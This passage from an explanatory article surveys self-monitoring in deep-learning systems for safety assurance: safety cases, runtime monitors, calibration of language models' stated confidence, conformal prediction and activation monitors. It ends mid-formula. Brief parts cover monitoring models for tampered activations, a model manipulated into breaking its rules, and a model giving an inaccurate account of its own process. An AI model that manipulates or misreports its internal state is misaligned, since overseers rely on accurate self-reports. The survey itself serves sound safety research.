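# Self-monitoring in deep-learning systems as a route to understandability for safety assurance

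## Why is it hard to show that a deep-learning system is safe?

A self-monitoring deep-learning system checks its own outputs or internal activity while it runs, and signals when it may be wrong. For example, a runway detector in an aircraft might attach a confidence score to each runway it finds, and a language model might output a confidence level with its answer. These signals can serve as alarms, and some researchers hope they can also supply part of the understanding that safety assurance has traditionally required. Safety assurance is the work of justifying a belief that a system will do harm rarely or never. It has traditionally relied on people understanding the system in detail, which is difficult with large neural networks.

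### Deep neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For a runway detector, the input is the colour and brightness of every pixel in a camera image, and the output might be the positions of the runway's four corners. Between the two lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero:

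*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* goes on to the units of the next layer. A network with several such layers is "deep".

The numbers *a* are the network's activations. The network computes new activations for every image, while its weights normally stay fixed once training ends. If a cloud drifts across the runway, for example, the activations change. This difference between activations and weights matters for all of self-monitoring.

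A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. Engineers collect images in which people have marked the runway and feed them through a network whose weights start out random. The program computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the marks. A method called backpropagation then works back from the output error to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies, reports that training adjusts millions or billions of weights and rarely brings the loss to zero. Even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee a correct output for a new image.

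Large language models are networks of the same general kind that work on text. They first learn to predict the next word from the words before it, so the text itself supplies the right answers. They are then trained further for tasks such as answering questions.

Engineers write down what a conventional component must do, but a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete, according to a National Academies committee. The network may also learn a pattern that nobody intended. The committee cites a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

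### Safety cases

No system is free of risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk, which combines the severity of a harm with its frequency, is below the level that society tolerates for that use. In many industries the developer has to show this in a safety case (also called an assurance case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the three parts of a safety case. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects the evidence to small claims, and the small claims to larger ones, up to a single claim at the top.

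Suppose the designers of a battery room cannot rule out fire. They install a smoke detector and a gas extinguisher, and their top claim is that a fire will go out before it reaches the corridor. Two smaller claims support it: the detector responds to smoke within twenty seconds, and the gas then fills the room densely enough to smother a flame. Smoke trials are evidence for the first, and measured gas concentrations are evidence for the second. Explaining why the two claims together are enough exposes an assumption that the door is shut. If staff prop the door open, the top claim fails even though every measurement is still correct. The extinguisher also introduces hazards, since it may not discharge when needed, so the designers repeat the process for those hazards.

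### How far testing can go

It would be simpler to test the thing for long enough. Whether that works depends on how rare the failures have to be.

The rules for commercial aircraft require that no catastrophic failure condition be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a failure rate no worse than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. This strict limit is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that rate would still have about a one-in-ten chance of suffering such a failure from just one of the many critical systems on board.

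Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a perfect test record is worth. Suppose a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Assume that failures strike at random at some constant rate λ, which nobody knows. For a given λ, the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). An observer with no other information can treat all values of λ as equally plausible before the test. The clean test record then counts in favour of each value in proportion to e^(−λ*t*₀), the chance that a system with that failure rate would have passed. Averaging over all values of λ gives

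P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours give a 91 percent chance of another hundred, an even chance of another thousand, and about one chance in a thousand of another million. Testers must observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more, which Bloomfield and Rushby calculate would take around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

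Littlewood and Strigini concede that the way the formula represents ignorance is open to dispute, but answer that no such objection removes a gap of several orders of magnitude. Classical statistics generally gives results within a factor of ten of theirs. The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that the test resembles real use. For a runway detector, the test would have to include haze, low sun, wet tarmac and worn paint in the proportions in which pilots meet them, and the testers would need a reliable way to tell which of the detector's answers were wrong.

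### What engineers know besides the test results

The result depends on the condition "with no other information". Builders of conventional systems have other information because they have examined the design. They list the hazards, derive requirements from them, turn the requirements into a specification and write code to match it. Reviewers then check that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that anything in the product beyond the requirements, such as the unused parts of a software library, can do no harm. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. Any code the tests don't run indicates that a test is missing or that the code should not be there.

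A well-founded belief that the design contains no faults reduces the testing required. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, reviewers who are 95 percent confident of this can expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours after *n* failure-free hours of testing. They also don't need assurance for the full billion hours on the first day. A small fleet in its first year might need assurance for 100,000 hours, which requires 10,000 hours of testing, a little over a year on a single machine. Failure-free service in that year then supports the next, as long as conditions do not change.

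Researchers disagree about whether the 95 percent can be justified. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify so strong a belief for complex software. If a development method has succeeded on all of *n* past projects, and nothing else is known about it, their formula puts the chance of success on the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh project falls short. Mathematical proofs help less than they seem to, because a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may be inaccurate. They concluded in 1993 that no method then existed for validating such extreme dependability in complex software. Bloomfield and Rushby are more confident, and cite the safety record of certified commercial aircraft. On either view, any confidence beyond what the test record supports has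 to come from people's understanding of how the system works.

### Why learned weights resist examination

A trained runway detector consists of millions of numbers, and a reviewer cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. Test coverage, which exposes untested code in a conventional program, also fails as a check. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can yield 100 percent coverage.

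It is hard to show that a network is safe by interpreting its weights. The National Academies observe that a network clearly extracts informative features from images, but that it is difficult to establish where each feature begins and ends. An inspector therefore cannot search the model for gaps and errors. Formal proof covers only narrow properties, such as stability under very small changes to the pixels, and the Academies' committee found that such methods do not scale to large networks. It is also hard to specify what to prove, because nobody knows how to write "there is a car in this picture" as a condition on pixel values.

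So verification has to rely on testing, which shows error rates far above what safety may require. The committee calls a 5 percent error rate excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, but notes that critical subsystems may have to meet a rate of 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts errors per image and the second is a rate of dangerous failure. A detector that processes many frames a second can correct an isolated error by voting across frames, but this doesn't help when errors come in runs, as they probably will in fog.

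Aviation bodies have drawn cautious conclusions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), warns that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from system to component, as conventional development does. An industry committee's draft standard, presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), leaves out the two most critical of aviation's assurance levels. There has been progress at the bottom of the scale, where Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, who is free to ignore it. The remaining difficulty is reaching high assurance, and it is disputed whether anyone can understand learned components well enough to do so.

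### Interpretability, explainability, transparency and understandability

Writers use several terms for the missing understanding, and use them inconsistently. Two reference points are TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC, and Ward's University of York guidance in *Interpretability techniques*.

| Term | Meaning | In a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
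| Interpretability | For Ward, the umbrella term for understanding how a model works or why it decides as it does. ISO/IEC define "intrinsic interpretability": the model holds its decision process in an intelligible form. | A short list of rules about edges and angles would have it. Millions of weights usually do not. |
| Explainability | For ISO/IEC, a property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. | An engineer can find out why the detector took a road for a runway. |
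| Transparency | For ISO/IEC, the communication of appropriate information about a system to the people concerned. For Ward, an understanding of how the model works. | The maker tells the airline what training data it used and in what weather the detector performs badly. |
| Understandability | The degree to which a given person can learn how a system works well enough to predict and explain its behaviour for a given purpose. | A safety assessor can foresee on which approaches the detector will fail. |

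The conflicting definitions of transparency are the most likely to mislead. A company can publish every weight and test result, and so go a long way towards transparency in the ISO/IEC sense, even if nobody has transparency in Ward's sense. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that some circles use "interpretability" for what ISO/IEC call explainability. EASA's definition of explainability, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, concerns information on *how* an application produces its results, whereas Ward would speak of *why*.

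Understandability is not in the ISO/IEC list of terms, but it is the closest word to what a safety case needs because it ties understanding to a person and a purpose. Ward similarly argues that before asking how interpretable a system must be, we should decide who needs to understand it, what they need to understand, and when. For example, an assessor with four months needs something different from a pilot who has four seconds to decide whether to trust a runway marking.

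Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an explanation may express either a *rationale*, meaning what the decision was based on, or a *justification*, meaning grounds that would be sufficient for the decision whether or not they played any part in it. This matters for systems that explain themselves, because an explanation can meet the definition and still give an investigator no information about what happened inside the network.

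The National Academies expect safety assurance to rely more on techniques such as uncertainty estimates and run-time monitoring where code review and requirements tracing fall short. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, likewise includes in reliability a system's ability to recognise when to defer, abstain or call for human oversight. If a network reliably warned of its own errors, engineers could learn something about where it fails, even if nobody could interpret its weights.

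## What counts as a system monitoring itself?

Whether a system counts as monitoring itself depends on what the monitor reads and on whether the verdict comes from the model or from a separate component. For example, there are at least four ways engineers could wire up a cockpit light that comes on when the pilot should not trust the runway detector.

The light could depend on a guard that has no connection to the detector. The guard might compare the aircraft's GPS position with the approach path, or measure the brightness of the camera image before the detector processes it. Replacing the detector would not change the guard's output.

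Engineers could instead attach a monitor to the finished detector without changing the detector. The monitor takes the detector's outputs or activations as input and checks, for example, whether the activations fall within the range produced during earlier correct detections.

Developers could also train the detector to judge whether an answer is reliable. In learning with rejection, for instance, they train a single network both to answer and to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong.

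Finally, a language model can describe its own state in words, for example by writing that it is unsure of a runway's length. These self-reports are easy to read but hard to trust, because a model can learn from human writing what a self-report sounds like. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing.

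| Arrangement | What it reads | Source of the verdict | Self-monitoring (narrow) | Self-monitoring (wide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External guard | The surroundings or the input | Separate component | No | No |
| Attached monitor | The model's outputs or activations | Separate component | No | Yes |
| Model that outputs its own chance of error | Its own activations | The model | Yes | Yes |
| Model that describes its state in words | Its own activations and the words it has already produced | The model | Yes | Yes |

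Under the narrow definition, a system monitors itself only if the model itself produces the assessment of whether it is failing. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) use a similar criterion in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They call a mechanism internal only if the model learns to predict its own failures, and they class a monitor that reads activations as external because it is a separate component. The wide definition also includes separate monitors whose assessments depend on the model's outputs or activations. A 2025 University of Edinburgh project description uses the wide definition when it describes tracking activation patterns in chip-factory networks as teaching systems to monitor themselves.

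The wide definition suits safety work better. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images can behave differently on new ones. The images alone therefore cannot show where a particular network is weak. A verdict that depends on the network's own activity can reflect those weaknesses, whichever component produces it. The narrow distinction matters more to the people who build and maintain the system. Training the answer and the verdict together can improve performance, but any change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole model. A separate monitor can be added to an existing model, and safety specialists who did not build the model can design the monitor.

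### Introspective robots

Roboticists used the word "introspection" well before language models could discuss themselves. In *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, Morris (2007) sent robots into mines and tunnels, some of them flooded or full of smoke. Failing hardware or a mistaken assumption in the software could leave a robot in an ambiguous state, so Morris added a framework that tracked the robot's own computational state and helped it choose what to do next.

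Grimmett, Paul and colleagues applied the idea to perception in *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), seeking classifiers that make mistakes only when they are uncertain. *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (2016), a longer account by Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, uses decision theory to explain the benefit. Suppose a robot car's classifier puts the chance of an obstacle ahead at *p*, and a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. Driving on has an expected loss of 100*p* and stopping has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the car should drive on only if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. If the classifier fails to recognise a pedestrian but still puts *p* at 30 percent, the car stops and the error does no harm, whereas at 0.1 percent the car drives on. Two classifiers with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

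Here the warning was part of the classifier's own output, but in *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) used a separate network to produce it. They flew a small drone through dense forest with a vision system that built a map from a single camera and used it to find obstacle-free paths. On data-gathering flights, they compared this map with a better one from a stereo pair of cameras to measure how often the vision system misjudged a path. The separate network learned to predict these errors from the camera images and the motion between them. When its score passed 0.5, the drone shifted position for a few seconds without turning, since sudden rotation was known to cause problems.

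This predictor is hard to classify. It reads only the input and has no access to the vision system during flight, which makes it an external guard. Yet it learned from that vision system's mistakes and might be a poor guide to another's. One could reasonably say that the drone as a whole monitors itself but its vision system does not. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) later generalised the approach. Its robots find their own errors without human labels, by checking whether results agree across sensors and over time, and then learn to predict those errors from raw sensor data. Ferreira and colleagues classify this line of work as input monitoring and suggest that access to the model's activations could improve it.

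Research on language models again applies the word to internal states, as in Morris's thesis. Earlier studies tested whether a model could estimate what it knew or predict its own behaviour, but most did not examine activations, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey's experiments alter the activations and check whether the model's self-reports change to match.

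### ODD, OOD and OMS monitors

Monitors for machine perception have multiplied, and researchers sort them in several ways. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) groups them by whether they read the input, the activations or the output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups them into three categories according to the threat each monitor is meant to catch.

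An ODD monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is specified to work. For one runway detector, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within four degrees of the centreline, in clear daylight, with the whole runway in view. The monitor applies explicit rules to such quantities, often using other sensors, and engineers can verify the rules one by one.

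An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks for inputs unlike the model's training data. Dario and colleagues restrict this category to inputs inside the ODD, so that the two categories do not overlap, and require the monitor to use only the input and related sensor data. For example, it might compare an image's brightness with the range in the training images.

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for inputs that a particular model gets wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. Nobody can map the model's scope directly, because that would require the true answer for every possible image. The monitor therefore looks for signs of error after the model has partly or fully processed the input.

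Any monitor that reads activations belongs in the OMS category, even if its inventors called it an OOD detector, as many did. Activations depend on both the image and the network's weights, so unusual activations may mean that the image is strange or that the network processed an ordinary image incorrectly. The signal can't distinguish between these cases and indicates only that the network is behaving differently from when it was right.

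This affects how testers should score such a monitor. If they check only whether it flags unfamiliar images, they will credit it for rejecting unfamiliar images that the model handles well, and give it no credit for catching mistakes on familiar ones. Dario and colleagues want testers to score OMS monitors against whether the model's answers were wrong.

Three landings at the same airport show what each monitor can catch that the others miss:

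- The aircraft approaches six degrees to one side of the centreline on a clear day. The image has ordinary brightness and contrast, and the detector finds the runway with ordinary activations. Only the ODD monitor objects, because it has the aircraft's position. It is right to do so even though the answer is correct, since the designers never specified that the detector should work from there.
- The aircraft is on the proper path in good weather, but the camera's exposure has drifted and the images are brighter than any in the training set. The position rules are satisfied, and the activations may still resemble those of a correct detection. The OOD monitor catches the brightness.
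- The path and the exposure are both normal, but the detector marks a taxiway instead of the runway. Neither the aircraft's position nor the image's brightness gives any hint of this. The OMS monitor can catch the error if the activations differ from those of correct detections. If they don't, the wrong answer passes all three monitors.

In these terms, ODD and OOD monitors are external guards, while OMS monitors are self-monitors in the wide sense. The forest drone's error predictor again has features of both, because it takes only images as input, as an OOD monitor does, but its designers trained it to predict the vision system's errors, which is the purpose of an OMS monitor.

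### Privileged access and second-order computation

Some researchers think self-monitoring in language models should mean more than this. The disagreement is over what a model's report about itself has to depend on.

Comșa and Shanahan define introspection broadly. They call a self-report introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. A model has no direct access to this setting, but it can infer from erratic wording in its own text that the temperature is high. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

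Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone else could read the same text and reach the same conclusion. They compare it to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but has not introspected. Song and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if its process for learning about its own state is more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

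This is one version of privileged access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, use a simpler version, drawing on research into human metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. They require the report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone does not reveal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests testing for privileged access by training a second model to predict the first model's responses. If the second model predicts them as well as the first does, there is no sign of privileged access.

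Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is still not enough. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, even judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody regards as introspection. They therefore also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of the model's own state rather than directly from the state. Lindsey has a similar requirement and illustrates it with a model whose activations an experimenter has pushed towards the word "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" only because the push has made that the most likely next word. The answer would be correct, but the model would not have registered anything about its own state before giving it.

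Singh and colleagues also describe a rule that satisfies every weaker test. Suppose that tampering with a network tends to increase the overall size of its activations. A programmer could add a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever

√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ²) > *T*

for some threshold *T*. The sentence may be reliably true, it is causally linked to the internal state, and someone with only the input could not tell that anyone had tampered. But the rule contains no representation of tampering, or of activations as activations. It connects a large number to a sentence, much as a bimetallic strip bends with temperature. A circuit inside a language model could work in the same way, and its reports would look identical to those of a genuine self-monitor.

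Telling the two apart requires evidence about the mechanism. Singh and colleagues would look for a signal that generalises across different kinds of abnormality and that the model uses elsewhere, for instance to hedge its answers. They would also check whether the signal responds to tampering itself or only to the large activations that usually accompany it, by testing each without the other. They concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

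### Does safety need the strict sense?

An alarm only has to be reliable. The battery room's smoke detector has no representation of fire, and the room's safety case doesn't need one. A threshold on activations can also work as an alarm, and its simplicity is partly an advantage. Ferreira and colleagues call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it helps make them dependable. An assessor can work out when a threshold will trip wrongly, which would be much harder for a self-representation spread across thousands of units in a language model.

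Privileged access matters more in practice. Song and colleagues argue that a self-report without it is effectively the same as an external evaluator's verdict. Such a report can still be useful. Lindsey gives the example of a model that detects from its own odd replies that a user has manipulated it into breaking its rules. But if an external guard already reads those replies, a safety case should not count the model's report as independent evidence.

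The definition that Song and colleagues propose also implies that a model's report no longer counts as introspection if someone attaches a monitor that uses little compute and reads the model's state as well as the model can report it. An engineer can safely ignore this consequence, because the system as a whole is no less safe with the monitor attached.

Second-order computation matters when people want to rely on a report outside the conditions in which they tested it, or to take its wording literally. The threshold rule's message, "my activations were altered", is true only as long as large activations and tampering coincide. A harmless but unusual input could trigger the rule, and careful tampering might not. Engineers can use the rule as an alarm for large activations, but an accident investigator who finds the message in a log should not treat it as a finding about the cause.

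## How can a network detect that its own answer may be wrong?

Detecting a possible error requires a quantity that tends to differ between right and wrong answers and that a computer can calculate without knowing the right answer. Engineers look for such a quantity in four main places: the scores a network gives to possible answers, the disagreement between several networks, the pattern of activations, and the record of the network's past errors.

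### Confidence scores

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score for each possible answer. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the raw scores *x* into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*x*ᵢ) / (e^(*x*₁) + e^(*x*₂) + … + e^(*x*ₙ))

Suppose a network that labels strips of tarmac gives "runway" a raw score of 2.0, "taxiway" 1.0 and "road" 0.1. Softmax turns these into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the network answers "runway" with a confidence of 0.66. A rejection rule discards any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the system discards this answer and raises an alarm. The rule needs almost no extra computing, because the network already produces the scores.

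The softmax formula does not ensure that answers with a confidence of 0.66 are right 66 percent of the time. Ferreira and colleagues describe softmax as merely a way of normalising scores that often yields overconfident predictions. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) trained a network called VGG-16 to sort small photographs into ten classes. They found that 63 percent of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted all of those errors.

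Softmax confidence is also unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, because softmax divides all the confidence among the known answers, with no option for "none of these". In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network that had learned only handwritten digits. The network labelled about 4,000 of them as a digit with a confidence of at least 0.95.

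A remedy called temperature scaling takes little computation. It divides every raw score by a constant *T* greater than 1 before applying softmax. With *T* = 3, the scores for the strip of tarmac become 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, so the answer is still "runway" but with much lower confidence. Using *T* = 3 and a threshold of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues could reject much of the clothing and still accept the digits. A threshold that works for clothing may not work for fog, and they concede that a single kind of unfamiliar image is a poor basis for designing a monitor.

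### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. The robot car's rule of stopping when the chance of an obstacle exceeds about 1 percent depends on calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

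ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |mean confidence in band *b* − accuracy in band *b*|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1. The result can change if the analyst draws the confidence bands differently.

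A well-calibrated model's confidence scores can still fail to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and attaches a confidence of 80 percent to every answer, its ECE is zero, but wrong answers get the same score as right ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

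The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95 percent confidence and 0.30 at 55 percent. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* = *q*, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

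### Stated confidence in language models

A language model can write its confidence next to its answer, for instance as a percentage. Customers can use this even when the company that runs the model doesn't reveal its internal probabilities. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers showed in 2022 that language models could sometimes judge their own answers and could learn to express calibrated uncertainty in words. Broader tests since then have found that models are systematically overconfident, that the wording of the request has large effects, and that no way of asking works best everywhere.

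The best large models judge fairly well how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. The questions included spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 percent would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, came last with 0.367. All of these models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date, but it still gives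 reason not to assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

The Brier score also rewards plain accuracy, so the effect of the stated percentages shows only in comparison with a constant percentage. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 percent of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 percent for every answer. It actually scored 0.103, which is better, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right only 70.5 percent of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating that percentage throughout, but actually scored 0.105. On this small test, the person seems to have had a better sense of which answers were wrong.

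More reasoning somewhat improved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25 percent confidence, as for a blind guess, but were right far more often than that. For an alarm, such underconfidence is better than overconfidence.

Small models, which are easier to fit into a vehicle or a phone, do far worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. In an audit of five models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. One of them, Google's Gemma-3-4B, was right only 15.7 percent of the time. Its stated confidence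 had an ECE of 0.78, worse than the already poor 0.50 for the probabilities it assigned to its output words. Models also sometimes failed to produce a confidence that a program could read, so an engineer who relies on the number has to decide what the system does when it is missing.

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, for example with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and the training program rewards the good ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that if a model almost always writes "95 percent", it almost never tries "40 percent", so the program has little chance to reward the lower number when it would have been right. The paper proposes training the model on examples with a wider spread of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts.

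Even perfectly calibrated confidence does not prevent errors unless the surrounding system uses it to decide when to reject an answer, check it or ask a person. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that a model can score well on calibration and still produce many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it outputs.

### Disagreement between networks

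Engineers can train several networks and check whether they agree, instead of relying on one network's confidence. In a deep ensemble, they train the same design several times, each from different random starting weights. The networks usually agree where the training data leave little doubt about the answer, and may disagree elsewhere.

For a classifier, the system averages the softmax outputs. For a measurement such as distance, Rabiee and Biswas combine the copies' estimates μ₁, …, μ_N into a mean μ and a variance. Their formula is equivalent to

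variance = σ² + (1/*N*) × [(μ₁ − μ)² + … + (μ_N − μ)²]

The second term measures how much the networks disagree. If three networks put an obstacle at 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 metres, the standard deviation is 8 centimetres. If they put it at 8, 10 and 12 metres, the mean is still 10 metres but the standard deviation is 1.6 metres, and a cautious robot would slow down. σ² represents the error each network would make even if they all agreed. Engineers have to tune it on data, and an ensemble without this tuning can be badly overconfident.

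Using three networks takes about three times as much computing as using one. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training by running a single network several times, with a random selection of its units switched off each time, but it still needs several runs for every image. A similar method works for language models, where a program can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, but this also takes extra computing.

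Ensembles fail when the copies make the same mistake. Different starting weights don't correct for a gap in the training data the copies share. If every bear in the training photographs stood in snow, all three networks may learn to identify bears by the snow, and then they will agree on the wrong animal.

### Conformal prediction

None of these numbers comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by comparing a new case with test cases whose answers are known. It outputs a set of answers, and the user chooses in advance how often the set may leave out the right one.

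The engineers first set aside *n* labelled examples that the network did not see in training. For each of these calibration examples they compute a nonconformity score, which is high when the network's output fits the true answer badly. One simple choice is 1 minus the softmax value of the true answer. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the *k*-th, where α is the allowed error rate and the brackets mean rounding up:

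*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 99 calibration examples and an allowed error of 10 percent, *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest calibration score. For a new image, the system scores each possible answer and keeps those that score no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the system keeps every answer with a softmax value of at least 0.30. An image with values of 0.66 for runway, 0.24 for taxiway and 0.10 for road yields the set {runway}. An image with values of 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24 yields {runway, taxiway}. The system can treat any set with more than one member as a warning.

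The proof combines the score of the new image's true answer with the 99 calibration scores, making 100 scores in total. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true answer whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 percent (ties can only raise it). This holds even if the network is bad or its softmax values are uncalibrated, but a bad network produces large sets.

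The guarantee depends on the assumption that the new data resemble the calibration data. The exact condition is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in among the old ones would not change the probabilities. For example, calibration images taken on clear mornings do not support a guarantee for images taken on hazy evenings.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all images, so the set could contain the right answer on every clear approach and miss it on most of the rare foggy ones. The guarantee also does not apply separately to single-answer sets, so fewer than 90 percent of them may be right. If 20 out of 100 images yield sets containing every possible answer, those 20 cannot be wrong, and all ten permitted errors may fall among the other 80, an error rate of 12.5 percent. The true coverage also depends on which 99 examples are used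 for calibration, and varies around 90 percent with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Very low error rates require very large calibration sets. The set must contain at least 1/α − 1 examples for *k* to be no larger than *n*. An allowed error of 1 percent requires 99 examples, and one in a billion requires almost a billion labelled images. Conformal prediction therefore has much the same limitation as the statistical testing that Littlewood and Strigini analysed.

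### Unusual activations

An activation monitor checks values computed inside the network, whereas confidence scores and prediction sets use only its output. To build the simplest version, engineers run the trained network on its training images, select those it answered correctly, and store the lowest and highest value that each monitored unit produced on them. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if any unit's value falls outside its stored range. Cheng and colleagues describe a version that uses all the training data, including images the network got wrong, and widens each range by a small margin.

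Suppose a network has only two monitored units. Four correctly answered images give the activation pairs (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4), so the monitor stores a range of 1 to 4 for each unit. The network then mistakes a taxiway for a runway and produces (6, 3). The monitor catches this error because the first activation is out of range. On another taxiway, the network makes the same mistake but produces (4, 1). The monitor accepts this answer because it checks each unit separately and both activations are within range. It misses that the combination is unusual. In the correct answers, the two activations tended to rise together, and a high first activation never occurred with a low second one.

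A distance-based monitor can use this relationship. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average of the stored points, after allowing for how the units vary together. For two units it is

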